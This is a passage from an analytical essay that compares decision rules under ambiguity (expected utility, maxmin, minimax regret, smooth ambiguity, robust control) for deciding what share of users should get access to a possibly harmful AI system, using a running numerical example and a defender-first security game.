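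The difference matters once there is a third model. Suppose the third model predicts 12 incidents, which would make full release lose 2 units, and new evidence makes that model almost certain to be correct. A developer maximising expected utility would withhold. A developer using Hurwicz's rule with an α of 15% would still release in full as long as L and H remained in the set, because the best and worst results would be unchanged.

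### Minimax regret

Savage also proposed minimax regret, in 1951, and Manski has since applied it to medicine and climate policy. The decision-maker picks the option whose largest regret across the model set is smallest:

choose a to minimise the largest regret(a, m) over all models m

If the developer can only release everything or nothing, the largest regret is 8 for withholding (when L is true) and 30 for full release (when H is true). A developer using minimax regret would therefore withhold, as would one using maxmin. The two rules differ in how much benefit would justify release. Under minimax regret, the developer would release if full release brought more than 21 units of benefit a quarter, because withholding would then have the larger regret. Under maxmin, it would withhold until the benefit exceeded 40 units, enough to outweigh all the incidents expected under H.

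The answer changes when the developer can choose any share. Releasing a share z has a regret of 8(1 − z) under L and 30z under H. The first falls as z rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

8(1 − z) = 30z, so z = 8/38 ≈ 21%

The largest regret is then 30 × 8/38, or about 6.3 units. The developer would gain 1.7 units if L is true and lose 6.3 if H is true. Manski shows that the answer is always a partial share when two options can be mixed and each is better under some model.

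Minimax regret leads to diversification because each option has its large regret under a different model. If the developer has released nothing, its largest possible regret comes from withholding a useful system, so a small release reduces that regret. Maxmin doesn't count forgone benefits as a loss, so a small release doesn't improve the worst case. The 21% is a share of access, not a weight, though it comes from an equation of the same form as the one for the break-even weight.

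Manski notes that the same formula can describe a lottery. The developer could release to everyone with a probability of 21%, and the average regret under each model would be the same as for releasing to a 21% share. But if H is true, the lottery carries a 21% chance of losing 30 units, while the partial release has an expected loss of 6.3 units. Few regulators would accept the lottery, but a rule based only on average regret gives no reason to prefer the partial release.

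In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024) square the regret before averaging it, so that one large mistake counts for more than several small ones. They illustrate the advantage with a trial in which a treatment succeeds 100 times and fails 99 times. The usual rule recommends treating everybody, but it would recommend treating nobody if one success had been a failure. With squared regret, the recommended share to treat is 54%, and the same change would lower it only to 46%.

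Squaring also produces a partial release for a developer that is happy to put a weight on H. Minimising the average squared regret gives

z = 64(1 − w) / [64(1 − w) + 900w]

where 64 and 900 are the squares of 8 and 30. With a weight of 10% on H, the share is 39%. So a partial release doesn't prove that the developer is averse to ambiguity, because it may only dislike large mistakes. In a related paper, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, combine squared regret with a minimax rule for cases where a trial's population may differ from the one the decision-maker cares about. They find that the best share is always partial, and that it moves towards one half as the possible difference grows.

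The best-known fault of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the developer adds a third option, publishing the weights, which would gain 40 units if L is true and lose 60 if H is true.

| Option | Largest regret without the third option | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 8 | 40 |
| Release in full by API | 30 | 32 |
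| Publish the weights | (not available) | 60 |

The developer would now release in full by API, although it had rejected that option before and nothing about it has changed. Allowing partial API access doesn't remove the problem, because the recommended share rises from 21% to 100%. A developer that wanted to justify a release could therefore add a bolder option to the list. To prevent this, a regulator could insist that the list be fixed before anyone calculates a regret, and that it exclude any option the developer couldn't lawfully or practically carry out.

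Minimax regret also depends on extreme models, though less abruptly than maxmin. If H predicted 400 incidents, the recommended share would fall from 21% to 2%. A partial release may also be unfair, because some people get the system and others with an equally good claim do not. If fairness requires treating everyone alike, the developer has to withhold the system, and its largest regret rises from 6.3 to 8.

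The calculation is easy here only because there are two models and no new data. When a choice depends on future results, analysts have worked out very few exact minimax-regret rules. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) describes a way to approximate them by computer.

### Smooth ambiguity

Expected utility has no place for ambiguity aversion, and maxmin has no room for degrees of it. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that lets the decision-maker choose how averse to be. The developer puts weights on the harm models, as under expected utility, but passes each model's expected result through a function φ before averaging:

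score(z) = (1 − w) × φ(8z) + w × φ(−30z)

If φ is a straight line, the developer chooses as it would under expected utility. If φ is concave, meaning it flattens as results improve, an extra unit of loss under a bad model matters more than an extra unit of gain under a good one. The developer then prefers options whose results vary less between models.

Klibanoff and colleagues criticise Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for mixing what people believe with how they feel about ambiguity. If one regulator uses a range of 5% to 15% for the weight on H and another uses 5% to 30%, the second may have worse information or may just be more cautious, and the range alone isn't enough to tell which. Their smooth rule represents beliefs with w and caution with φ, so two regulators can accept the same evidence and state exactly how much more cautious one of them is.

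A convenient choice is φ(u) = −exp(−θu), where θ measures the degree of ambiguity aversion. Klibanoff and colleagues show that this form represents constant ambiguity aversion. In practice, adding the same amount to every result leaves the developer's choice unchanged. To find the best share, the developer sets the extra gain under L from a slightly larger release equal to the extra loss under H, after weighting both:

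8(1 − w) × exp(−8θz) = 30w × exp(30θz)

Solving for z gives

z = ln[8(1 − w) / (30w)] / (38θ)

A negative z means withholding, and a z above 1 means full release. With a weight of 10% on H, z = ln(2.4)/(38θ), or roughly 0.023/θ. The share is 23% at θ = 0.1 and 46% at θ = 0.05, and the developer should release in full if θ is 0.023 or less. The next table gives the shares for other weights.

| Ambiguity aversion | Share if weight on H is 5% | Share if it is 10% | Share if it is 20% | Full release only if weight is below |
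|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (expected utility) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21% |
| θ = 0.05 | 85% | 46% | 3% | 3.8% |
| θ = 0.1 | 43% | 23% | 2% | 0.6% |

Ambiguity aversion doesn't change the weight on H at which the developer should withhold the system. If that weight is 21% or more, even the smallest release loses on average, so the developer should release nothing, whatever the value of θ. Below 21%, a more averse developer releases less but always releases something. As θ grows without limit, the share released shrinks towards zero, which is the maxmin answer.

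A simple choice makes these values of θ easier to understand. If an option gains 10 units under one model and loses 10 under another, and the two models are equally likely, its average result is zero. A decision-maker with θ = 0.1 would give up 4.3 units to avoid this option, and one with θ = 0.05 would give up 2.4. A regulator could ask its board how much it would give up in such a case and work out θ from the answer.

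Ambiguity lowers the value of full release much more, because its possible results are so far apart. With a weight of 10% on H and θ = 0.1, a developer would value full release the same as a certain loss of 8.8 units, although its average result is a gain of 4.2. The developer would value a 23% release the same as a certain gain of about 0.5.

The smooth rule has the same weakness as expected utility, that someone has to choose the weights, and someone must also choose θ. The effect of a given θ depends on the unit of harm and the length of the commitment. If the developer had to commit for a year, the stakes would be four times as large (+32 or −120), and the recommended share at θ = 0.1 would fall from 23% to 6%. The shares recommended by expected utility, maxmin and minimax regret would not change. Anyone who reports a value of θ should therefore say what counts as one unit of harm and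 how long the commitment lasts.

A more technical objection is that the rule was originally justified using people's preferences between bets on which probability model is correct. Such bets can be hard to settle, because people may never find out whether L or H was true. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, instead justify the rule using preferences between ordinary options. They pay particular attention to cases where the decision-maker believes that enough data would reveal the correct model. L and H are such a case if the developer can count incidents reliably after release.

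### Robust control

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent reached a similar rule by borrowing from control theory, where engineers design systems that still work when the engineers' model of them is slightly wrong. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) describes their approach as a search for the worst case among models close to a reference model, in contrast to Wald's search across every possibility.

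Applied to the weights in the running example, their "multiplier" rule works like this. The developer starts with its best guess w for the weight on H. An imaginary opponent may then replace w with any other weight p, but has to pay the developer a penalty that grows with the distance between them. The developer picks the share with the best result after the opponent has done its worst:

value(z) = smallest, over all p, of 8z(1 − p) − 30zp + (1/θ) × D(p, w)

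D is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D(p, w) = p × ln(p/w) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − w)]

It is zero when p equals w. A large θ makes the penalty small, so the opponent can push the weight a long way.

Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, sets out a known identity that solves this minimisation, using a penalty parameter equal to 1/θ here. In the running example it gives

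value(z) = −(1/θ) × ln[(1 − w) × exp(−8θz) + w × exp(30θz)]

The expression inside the square brackets is the smooth rule's score with its sign reversed. A share that raises the score therefore raises this value too, so both rules lead to the same choice of z.

The identity also gives the weight that the opponent would pick. At z = 23%, with w = 10% and θ = 0.1, the opponent raises the weight on H to 21%, which is the break-even weight. As the developer increases the release, the opponent has more to gain from moving the weight towards H. The developer stops when the opponent's weight reaches break-even, because releasing a little more would then no longer be worthwhile.

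The result depends on penalizing distance. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) describes a closely related rule that limits the distance instead. In the running example, a fixed limit would let the opponent choose any weight within a certain range. The developer would then be following Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule again, and would release either everything or nothing.

So far the developer has doubted the weights it puts on the models but trusted each model's predictions. Hashidate gives doubt about the weights and doubt about the predictions separate penalties, and proves that the two merge into a single relative-entropy penalty only if they have the same strength. Suppose the developer doubts each model's predicted incidents as strongly as it doubts the weights, and each model assumes that incidents occur independently at a steady rate. At θ = 0.1, the added doubt has the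 same effect as raising the number of incidents in both models by about 5%. The recommended share falls from 23% to 20%, so most of the caution in this example comes from not knowing which model is right.

### Rules that only exclude options

Some decision theorists think weak evidence shouldn't always produce a single answer. Their rules remove the options that are hard to defend and leave the choice among the rest to judgement. Both main rules start from a range of weights.

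The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility, which permits an option if it has the best expected result for at least one weight in the range. The statistician Peter Walley favoured maximality, which permits an option unless some single alternative has a better expected result at every weight in the range. Every E-admissible option is also maximal, but not every maximal option is E-admissible.

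If the developer's range for the weight on H is 5% to 15%, both rules permit only full release. If the range is 25% to 40%, they permit only withholding. If the range includes 21%, as 5% to 30% does, they permit both withholding and full release, and the developer has to choose between them some other way.

The two rules differ on releasing to a tenth of users. If screening the first users lowers this option's value by 0.1 units, it yields +0.7 under L and −3.1 under H. It then beats withholding only when the weight on H is below about 18%, and beats full release only when the weight is above about 21%. No weight meets both conditions, so releasing to a tenth is never the best option and E-admissibility excludes it. It remains maximal because it beats withholding at low weights and full release at high ones, so neither alternative is better throughout the range.

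A developer that accepts E-admissibility therefore can't justify a costly small release by ambiguity alone. It would have to show that the small release produces useful information or reduces harm more than proportionally. The one-quarter example doesn't account for either effect.

These rules are useful to a regulator that wants to reject indefensible plans without choosing one itself, but they may exclude very little. If the weights range from 0% to 100%, maximality permits every share of access, and the regulator has no grounds to object to any plan.

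### Reporting the answers

The table gives each rule's answer for one quarter, with no learning between stages.

| Rule | What the decision-maker supplies | Answer in the running example | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A weight on each model | Full release if the weight on H is below 21%, otherwise withhold | The weights may be arbitrary |
| Maxmin | The model set | Withhold | One extreme model can determine the choice |
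| Maxmin with a range of weights | The range | Full release if the whole range is below 21%, otherwise withhold | The range mixes beliefs with caution |
| Hurwicz | A degree of pessimism | Full release if pessimism is below 21%, otherwise withhold | It takes no account of models between the extremes |
| Minimax regret, all or nothing | The model set and a list of options | Withhold | Adding an option can change the choice among the others |
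| Minimax regret, any share | The model set and a list of options | Release 21% | Same as above |
| Smooth ambiguity, or multiplier rule | Weights and θ | With 10% on H: 23% at θ = 0.1, 46% at θ = 0.05 | Both inputs need judgement, and θ depends on the units |
| E-admissibility or maximality | A range of weights | No single answer if the range includes 21% | It may exclude very little |

The shares of 21% and 23% are close by coincidence. Minimax regret doesn't use the weight on H, whereas the smooth share depends heavily on it. With a weight of 5% on H, the smooth share at θ = 0.1 would be 43%, and the minimax regret share would still be 21%. A developer shouldn't present the similar figures as two independent arguments for releasing about a fifth.

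The rules' recommendations range from 0% to 100%, so a developer could decide what it wants first and then find a rule to support it. The best protection is to name the rule, the list of options and any value of θ before the harm estimates arrive. If a regulator has to approve the release, it should see these choices when the developer makes them.

The release memorandum should then give the break-even weight and the range of weights that competent advisers defend, because comparing them shows what kind of disagreement remains. If advisers put the weight on H between 25% and 40%, then expected utility, both versions of maxmin and the smooth rule all lead to withholding. Anyone who still wants a partial release has to rely on minimax regret, or on a benefit that the one-quarter calculation leaves out.

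If the advisers' range is 5% to 15%, expected utility favours full release across the whole range. The smooth rule with θ = 0.1 gives shares between about 11% and 43%, and Wald's maxmin still gives zero. The advisers are then disagreeing mostly about how cautious to be, so more evidence about attackers may narrow the range of shares but can't settle the argument unless it removes H from the set. If the range is 10% to 40%, the evidence matters a great deal. The developer should say so and look for a way to learn how skilled the attackers are before arguing about θ.

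## How much aversion to ambiguity is justified

With a weight of 10% on model H, a developer that maximises expected utility releases the system in full, while one that uses the smooth rule with θ = 0.1 releases 23%. Both have the same evidence and beliefs, so the whole gap comes from θ, which measures ambiguity aversion. Someone deciding on behalf of the public needs a reason to set θ above zero.

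Other kinds of caution are easy to mistake for ambiguity aversion. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two bets on a fair coin. One wins 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average. Someone who accepts only the smaller bet is avoiding a large loss, not ambiguity, because the odds are known. A developer that fears a catastrophe should therefore start by assigning a larger harm to it, and use θ only for the extra dislike of not knowing whether L or H is true.

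### What people choose in experiments

Ellsberg's urn experiments tested only a moderate chance of winning something, though they made ambiguity aversion look like a general human trait. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested a wider range of bets with 501 people. Each participant chose between a bag with a known mixture of coloured chips and one with an unknown mixture. Participants picked their own colour before hearing the rules, so nobody could rig the unknown bag against them. The table shows how many preferred the unknown bag when they could win or lose €20.

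| Bet | Everyone | Only people who were clearly not neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning | 38.9% | 15.4% |
| 50% chance of losing | 47.9% | 64.7% |
| 10% chance of winning | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| 10% chance of losing | 63.0% | 28.0% |

The first row is Ellsberg's case, where most people were averse to ambiguity, but only slightly. The median participant treated the unknown bag as equivalent to a known 48% chance of winning, which amounts to giving up €0.40. Some earlier studies had put the equivalent chance near 30%. Across all the bets, between 63% and 82% of people made choices consistent with not caring about ambiguity.

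The last column matches a pattern that *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), a review by Trautmann and van de Kuilen, found in earlier experiments. People avoid ambiguity about moderately likely gains and unlikely losses, and seek it for unlikely gains and moderately likely losses. An unlikely loss is the closest match to a rare disaster after a release, and the two columns show opposite results for that bet. The groups in the last column had only 17 to 26 people each, so neither result is a sound basis for policy. Kocher and colleagues published the study in a journal under a milder title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018).

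Ambiguity aversion may be a mistake even if everyone shares it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, cite an experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy that suggests this. About 80% of his participants were ambiguity averse, including 95% of those who could not correctly combine the known probabilities of a two-stage lottery. Of those who could, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity. A defender of the smooth rule could answer that some people deliberately treat uncertainty about the odds differently from uncertainty about the draw. The dispute matters because a regulator has some reason to respect the public's aversion if it is a preference, but none if it is an arithmetic error.

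### Caution towards people who know more

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people bring a sensible habit from ordinary life into the laboratory. Someone who offers a bet on a horse or sells a used car usually knows more about it than the other party, so it is wise to refuse when the odds are unclear. The habit does not help in an experiment with a fair draw. Chen tested this explanation in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* by making sure that nobody else knew the odds either, and his participants then preferred the ambiguous bet. But the habit may not fully explain the aversion, because the experimenters in the study by Kocher and colleagues did not know what was in the unknown bag, and most people still avoided it in Ellsberg's case.

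A release decision resembles the used car more than the urn. A regulator hears about a system from a developer that has more information and wants approval. Attackers choose their methods after the release and may look for weaknesses that the tests missed. Both are good reasons for caution, but they belong in the harm models. The regulator can put more weight on H when a developer withholds test results, and the developer can raise its estimate of the share of skilled attackers. If they also raise θ for these reasons, they count the same reasons twice.

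### Arguments for an averse rule

Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argue that a rational belief needs a justification, and that in some problems the evidence justifies no single set of probabilities. A developer choosing between 5% and 30% for the weight on H may well face such a problem. The critics Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) partly agree, granting in *Rejoinder* that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable.

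This is a strong argument for reporting a range of weights, but a weaker one for acting on the worst weight, because someone could accept the range and still choose optimistically. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, therefore separates ambiguity from aversion to it and proposes that a decision-maker look for a "robust" choice, one that does not depend on an arbitrary guess.

Nehring's example is a version of Pascal's wager with many rival gods. If any god exists, a secular life is worth −10, the right faith +9 and a wrong faith −11. If none exists, a secular life is worth 0 and any faith −1. With one possible god, faith is easy to defend. With more than 20 and no reason to favor any of them, picking a faith at random is worse on average than a secular life, whichever god exists or if none does. Nehring concludes that a person who picks one anyway is relying on a hope they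 cannot justify. The right choice can therefore depend on which other options are available, so minimax regret's sensitivity to the list of options looks less like a plain error.

People who will live with the decision also disagree about the harm. Say half of them put 5% on H and the other half 30%. Full release is then worth +6.1 units by the first half's beliefs and −3.4 by the second's. A developer who averaged their weights would get 17.5% and a gain of about 1.4 units, and so would release, whereas maxmin over the range gives the more worried half a veto.

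A veto seems fair if the worried people would suffer the harm and get none of the benefit, like the patients of a hospital whose network is attacked. But this argument rests on consent and fairness, so it would still apply if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that an agent acting for one client can copy that client's attitude to risk. A developer cannot do that for everyone affected by a release.

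Expected utility already accounts for much of the disadvantage of irreversibility, so irreversible losses justify less ambiguity aversion than they seem to. Suppose that a release would last four quarters and that the developer would learn after the first which model is true. With 10% probability on H, an irreversible full release is worth 4 × 4.2 = 16.8 units. If the developer can withdraw access after the first quarter, the release is worth 0.9 × 32 − 0.1 × 30 = 25.8 units. A developer with no ambiguity aversion would therefore give up as much as 9 units to keep the release reversible.

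### Changes of plan and unwanted information

The case against ambiguity aversion is strongest when decisions come one after another, as in staged deployment. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use another of Ellsberg's urns, with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion, and every winning bet pays 10. A person using maxmin prefers betting on black to betting on red, but prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", because exactly two thirds of the balls are red or yellow.

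Suppose this person bets on "red or yellow", then learns that the ball is not yellow and may switch from red to black. They switch, because black now has at least a one-in-three chance and red might have none. But planning to switch whenever the ball is not yellow is in effect betting on "black or yellow", which they rejected at the start. A person who foresees this would prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow. Their chosen bet has a worst-case expected value of 6.7 and the rejected one has 3.3, so they would pay up to the difference to avoid free information.

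Sticking to the original plan causes a different problem. Al-Najjar and Weinstein imagine that the person can pay 3 beforehand to add a prize for yellow. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the plan is to choose red if the person has paid and black if they have not. The remaining choice is the same in both cases apart from the 3 already spent, so a sunk cost determines the bet.

The developer in the running example could face a similar problem. Suppose it puts exactly 15% on H, which makes full release worth +2.3 units. A free survey of hacker forums will show either a quiet week or a busy one, with equal probability, but nobody knows how to interpret the result. A quiet week could mean that attackers have lost interest or that the skilled ones are hiding. After either result, the weight on H could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. If it is 0% after one result, it is 30% after the other, so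 the average remains 15%. Whatever the survey shows, a developer using maxmin with a range of weights would assume 30%, value full release at −3.4 units and withhold the system. By its original estimate, it would have been 2.3 units better off without the survey.

Expected utility never gives a reason to refuse free information, because such information can never lower the expected result. Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticize the smooth rule as well as maxmin, although the conflicts cause smaller losses as θ approaches zero.

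### What the replies cost

Defenders of ambiguity aversion accept these examples but deny that they prove irrationality. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Siniscalchi (2009) argues that a theorist can fully keep only two of three attractive properties: the freedom to model any attitude to ambiguity, consequentialism (a choice depends only on what can still happen), and dynamic consistency (carrying out the plan that looked best at the start).

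Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency. His decision-maker foresees the change of mind and plans around it. On this view, people who refuse information still value it, but they value commitment more. The developer could read the survey safely if it could bind itself to release after either report, and a gate written down beforehand might bind it. But it would then have to go through with a release now worth −3.4 units under its own rule. A developer unable to bind itself would have a reason to avoid tests, which is a dangerous incentive in a safety programme.

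Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's recursive multiple priors approach keeps consequentialism and prevents reversals by restricting the set of probabilities. If the set contains several interpretations of a quiet week and several of a busy one, it must also contain every combination of them. In the survey example, the set would have to allow 30% after both reports, so the initial weight on H would range from 0% to 30%. The developer would then withhold from the start and never change its mind, but it would have to give up its belief that the initial weight is exactly 15%. In the urn example, a person would have to allow a one-in-nine chance of black even though they know that a third of the balls are black.

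Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff would give up consequentialism. Their decision-maker discards any probabilities that would overturn the original plan. This preserves consistency, but two people with the same information can interpret it differently because they made different plans, so a regulator would find such reasoning hard to audit.

None of these replies addresses the problem that maxmin ignores evidence that weakens a model without removing it from the set. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, illustrate this with a robot that has dropped 1,000 cupcakes and thinks that either one or ten broke. Even if a passer-by reports that the first 990 are fine, the robot keeps both hypotheses and has no record that the ten-broken hypothesis has become less credible.

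Halpern and Leung's solution is to weight each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence, then multiply its regret by that weight. If the observations in the running example were ten times as likely under L as under H, the developer would solve 8(1 − z) = 0.1 × 30z, and its share would rise from 21% to 73%. With enough data, the rule converges to expected utility. But it assumes that the process behind the observations stays the same, which would be false if attackers changed their methods.

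### When withholding is also ambiguous

So far withholding has had a certain result of 0, which is why every increase in aversion has favoured it. In practice, withholding can do harm that release would have prevented. Defenders may leave flaws unrepaired because they lack the system, and users may turn to a less safe rival. Let D be the harm per quarter if nobody gets access, and suppose that it falls in proportion as access widens. The net result is then

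under L: 8z − D(1 − z)

under H: −30z − D(1 − z)

D must not include the 10 units of ordinary benefit, which the calculation already counts. If D could be anything from 0 to some highest credible value, the rules give these answers:

| Highest credible D | Maxmin | Minimax regret, any share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Withhold | 21% |
| 10 | Withhold | 38% |
| 30 | Every share ties | 56% |
| 40 | Release in full | 62% |

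Once the highest credible D exceeds 30, maxmin recommends full release even if the developer is as cautious as before, because the worst case from withholding is now worse than the worst case from releasing.

The smooth rule can also change direction and favour a wider release. Suppose everyone agrees that full release would cause 16 incidents a quarter, a loss of 6 units, but nobody knows whether D is 0 or 10. With equal weights on the two values, withholding loses 5 units on average, so a developer that maximises expected utility withholds. At θ = 0.1, the developer treats withholding as a certain loss of 6.2 units. It therefore prefers full release to withholding, but it would most like to release at a share of about 59%.

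Maxmin's sensitivity to extreme models now favours reckless deployment, because a developer can always imagine a rival whose system would do terrible damage if the developer's own stayed off the market. The regulator should require a mechanism and some evidence for it before accepting a high D, just as it should for a high harm rate. For example, the developer should show which users would switch, to what, and how much more dangerous the substitute is. The regulator should also ask whether a small release to defenders would prevent most of the harm, since D would then fall much faster than the formula assumes.

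### Defaults and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to say what to do when evidence of harm is inconclusive. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states a mild version, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

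The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle can forbid every course of action, because regulation and delay create risks too. In the running example, a rule against any option that might do serious harm would forbid both full release, because of H, and withholding, if D might be 40. People who think the principle gives clear advice have usually already decided which option counts as doing nothing.

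That decision can determine the outcome. The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that people with a range of weights keep the status quo unless an alternative is better at every weight in the range. With D at 0 and a range of 5% to 30%, full release is worth between +6.1 and −3.4 units. Given the same evidence, a developer following Bewley would hold back an unreleased system but keep an already public one available.

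There are still good reasons to make the developer produce the evidence. It has the system, the test results and the money for more tests, and it profits from approval. But the developer should be able to meet that burden. If Krueger is right that existing tests cannot show a system to be safe, requiring proof of safety would amount to a permanent ban. In the running example, a regulator could instead ask the developer to show that the weight on H is below the 21% break-even point, or below a stricter limit that the regulator has published and explained.

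### Putting a number on the aversion

Most of the good arguments for caution in this debate do not depend on ambiguity aversion. They concern severe harm, hidden information, unfair burdens and irreversible mistakes, which fit more naturally elsewhere in the analysis. The remaining argument is that any single weight is hard to defend, which can justify a modest θ but hardly justifies maxmin. A decision-maker who uses a positive θ should state its value, say whose attitude it represents, and apply it to benefits, harms and delay alike.

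A board that claims to speak for the public should derive θ from the public's answers rather than its own members', and should ask more than once. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, about 27% of the people who faced Ellsberg's bet changed their answer when they saw the same choice again in a list. Because people respond differently to gains and losses, a question about lives saved may also produce a different θ from one about lives lost.

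Applying θ consistently can greatly change the decision. The next table uses θ = 0.1, a weight of 10% on H, and equal weights wherever there are two possible values. It treats all the uncertainties as independent.

| What the developer takes into account | Recommended share |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity about harm only | 23% |
| Also a known cost of withholding, D = 5 | 41% |
| D is 0 or 10 instead | 45% |
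| Also an uncertain benefit from full release, 5 or 15 units | 42% |

Most of the increase comes from counting the losses from withholding at all, and ambiguity about those losses adds only four percentage points. Ambiguity about the benefit lowers the share, so applying θ consistently doesn't always favour release. A regulator that applies θ to harm but refuses to apply it to delay prefers withholding, and should defend that preference openly.

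## Choosing the size and the recipients of the first stage

Minimax regret led to a 21% release share when harm was assumed to grow in proportion to access. Developers who want to start small often make the same assumption, that a tenth of the users will do a tenth of the harm. This assumption is reasonable if every user poses a small, independent risk. But if a few malicious groups could do nearly all the harm, a release to a tenth of the public may already include one of them.

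### When a small release does most of the harm

Suppose that under model H about ten capable criminal groups want access, and that any one of them would cause all 40 incidents in a quarter, perhaps by selling its method to the others. If the developer admits a share z of applicants at random, it lets in 10z of these groups on average. The chance that it lets in at least one is about 1 − exp(−10z), so the expected number of incidents is

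40 × (1 − exp(−10z))

A 10% release lets in one group on average and has a 63% chance of letting in at least one, so its expected harm is about 63% of the full harm. The benefit is still proportional to z, and model L is unchanged.

| Share released | Net result under H if harm is proportional | Incidents if one group is enough | Net result under H if one group is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.3 | 3.8 | −3.7 |
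| 10% | −3 | 25.3 | −24.3 |
| 37% | −11.1 | 39.0 | −35.3 |
| 100% | −30 | 40.0 | −30.0 |

In the last column, releasing to 37% of users is worse than releasing to everyone. At 37%, at least one group almost certainly has access already, so each further user adds benefit but hardly any harm.

To find the minimax-regret share, the developer again sets the regret under L equal to the regret under H:

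8(1 − z) = 40 × (1 − exp(−10z)) − 10z

The solution is a share of about 2%, which makes the largest regret 7.8 units, compared with 8 for withholding the system altogether. In the proportional case, a partial release reduced the largest regret to 6.3. Hedging is therefore little reason for a small release here.

A small first stage also does worse under the other rules. With a weight of 10% on H, full release still gains 4.2 units on average, but any release below about 48% now has an average loss, which is 1.7 units for a 10% release. The smooth rule with θ = 0.1, which previously recommended a 23% release, now recommends withholding.

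If the developer still wants a small stage to learn which model is true, it should consider making the stage shorter too. Under this version of H, a 10% release causes about two incidents a week, while under L it causes about one every 65 weeks. A developer that could detect incidents as they happened would have strong evidence within two weeks, with about 4 units of harm if H is true. But a short stage won't provide that evidence if attackers wait before using what they have learned, or if victims take months to notice.

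### What dosage studies add

Doctors face a similar problem when they choose a dose, because a larger dose usually brings both more benefit and more side effects. Manski (2023), in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, considers a drug that researchers have tested at a full dose and at zero, but not at half. He assumes only that a higher dose prevents disease whenever a lower dose would, and causes a side effect whenever a lower dose would.

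These assumptions leave the effect of a half dose very uncertain. In Manski's numerical example, a patient with neither disease nor side effects scores 1 and a patient with both scores 0. The average score is 0.44 without treatment and 0.65 at the full dose, but at half the dose it could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.81. The half dose could be worse than no treatment because patients might get the side effects at a low dose and the benefit only at a high one.

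If the drug costs nothing, 69% of patients get the full dose under minimax regret and 31% get the half dose. If each step up in dose costs 0.15, 59% go untreated and 41% get the half dose. Under maxmin, no one gets the half dose in either case, because its worst possible result is worse than that of an option doctors have already tested.

A developer that knows only that harm rises with access is in an even weaker position. If full release would cause 40 incidents under H, a 10% release could cause any number from 0 to 40. The developer has to argue for a particular relationship between access and harm, and should include that argument in the release memorandum. Manski's analysis also treats the dose as a one-time choice, so it leaves out the value of what doctors might learn from the first patients.

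The relationship between access and benefit matters too. Manski cites modelling which suggests that doctors could halve the doses used in some cancer trials without making the drugs less effective. If a small release can similarly deliver a large part of the benefit, the case for it improves. Let b be the share of the full benefit that a stage delivers and e the share of the full harm that it causes. The net results are

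under L: 10b − 2e

under H: 10b − 40e

The stage is worth having even under H if b is more than four times e. It then beats withholding under both models, so none of the rules in this comparison leads to withholding. A random tenth of users does not meet this condition, because b and e are both 10% at best. A group of partners that delivered 20% of the benefit and 2% of the harm would meet it, gaining about 2 units under L and 1.2 under H.

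Choosing recipients carefully can therefore reduce the harm without giving up the benefit. If one criminal group can cause all the harm, cutting a random release from 10% to 1% reduces the incidents from 25.3 to 3.8, but it also gives up nine tenths of the benefit. Screening out nine of every ten criminal groups from the 10% release reduces the incidents by the same amount and keeps the benefit. To break even under H, a 10% release would need screening that stopped about 97.5% of criminal groups. That standard would be hard to meet with a form on a website, but perhaps not with a list of organisations that the developer has chosen by name.

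### A head start for defenders

In computer security, a system that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, so giving it to defenders first may prevent some later attacks. Landolt and colleagues model this as a game with three players: an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by choosing a window W, the number of weekly rounds during which only the defender has the new model. If W is 0, both sides get the model at the same time. The lab can also impose an embargo, which keeps the model from both sides for all 48 rounds of the game.

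The defender then races to fix flaws before the attacker can exploit them. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch (a repair), test it and ship it to users. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is public, the attacker can instead find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software. Each side attempts one step on one flaw per round, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has.

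An attacker with a working exploit can strike in every remaining round. A strike does 1 unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, and proportionally less as more people install it. Users take nine weeks to finish installing a patch, based on the 63 days software companies take on average to fix a known flaw.

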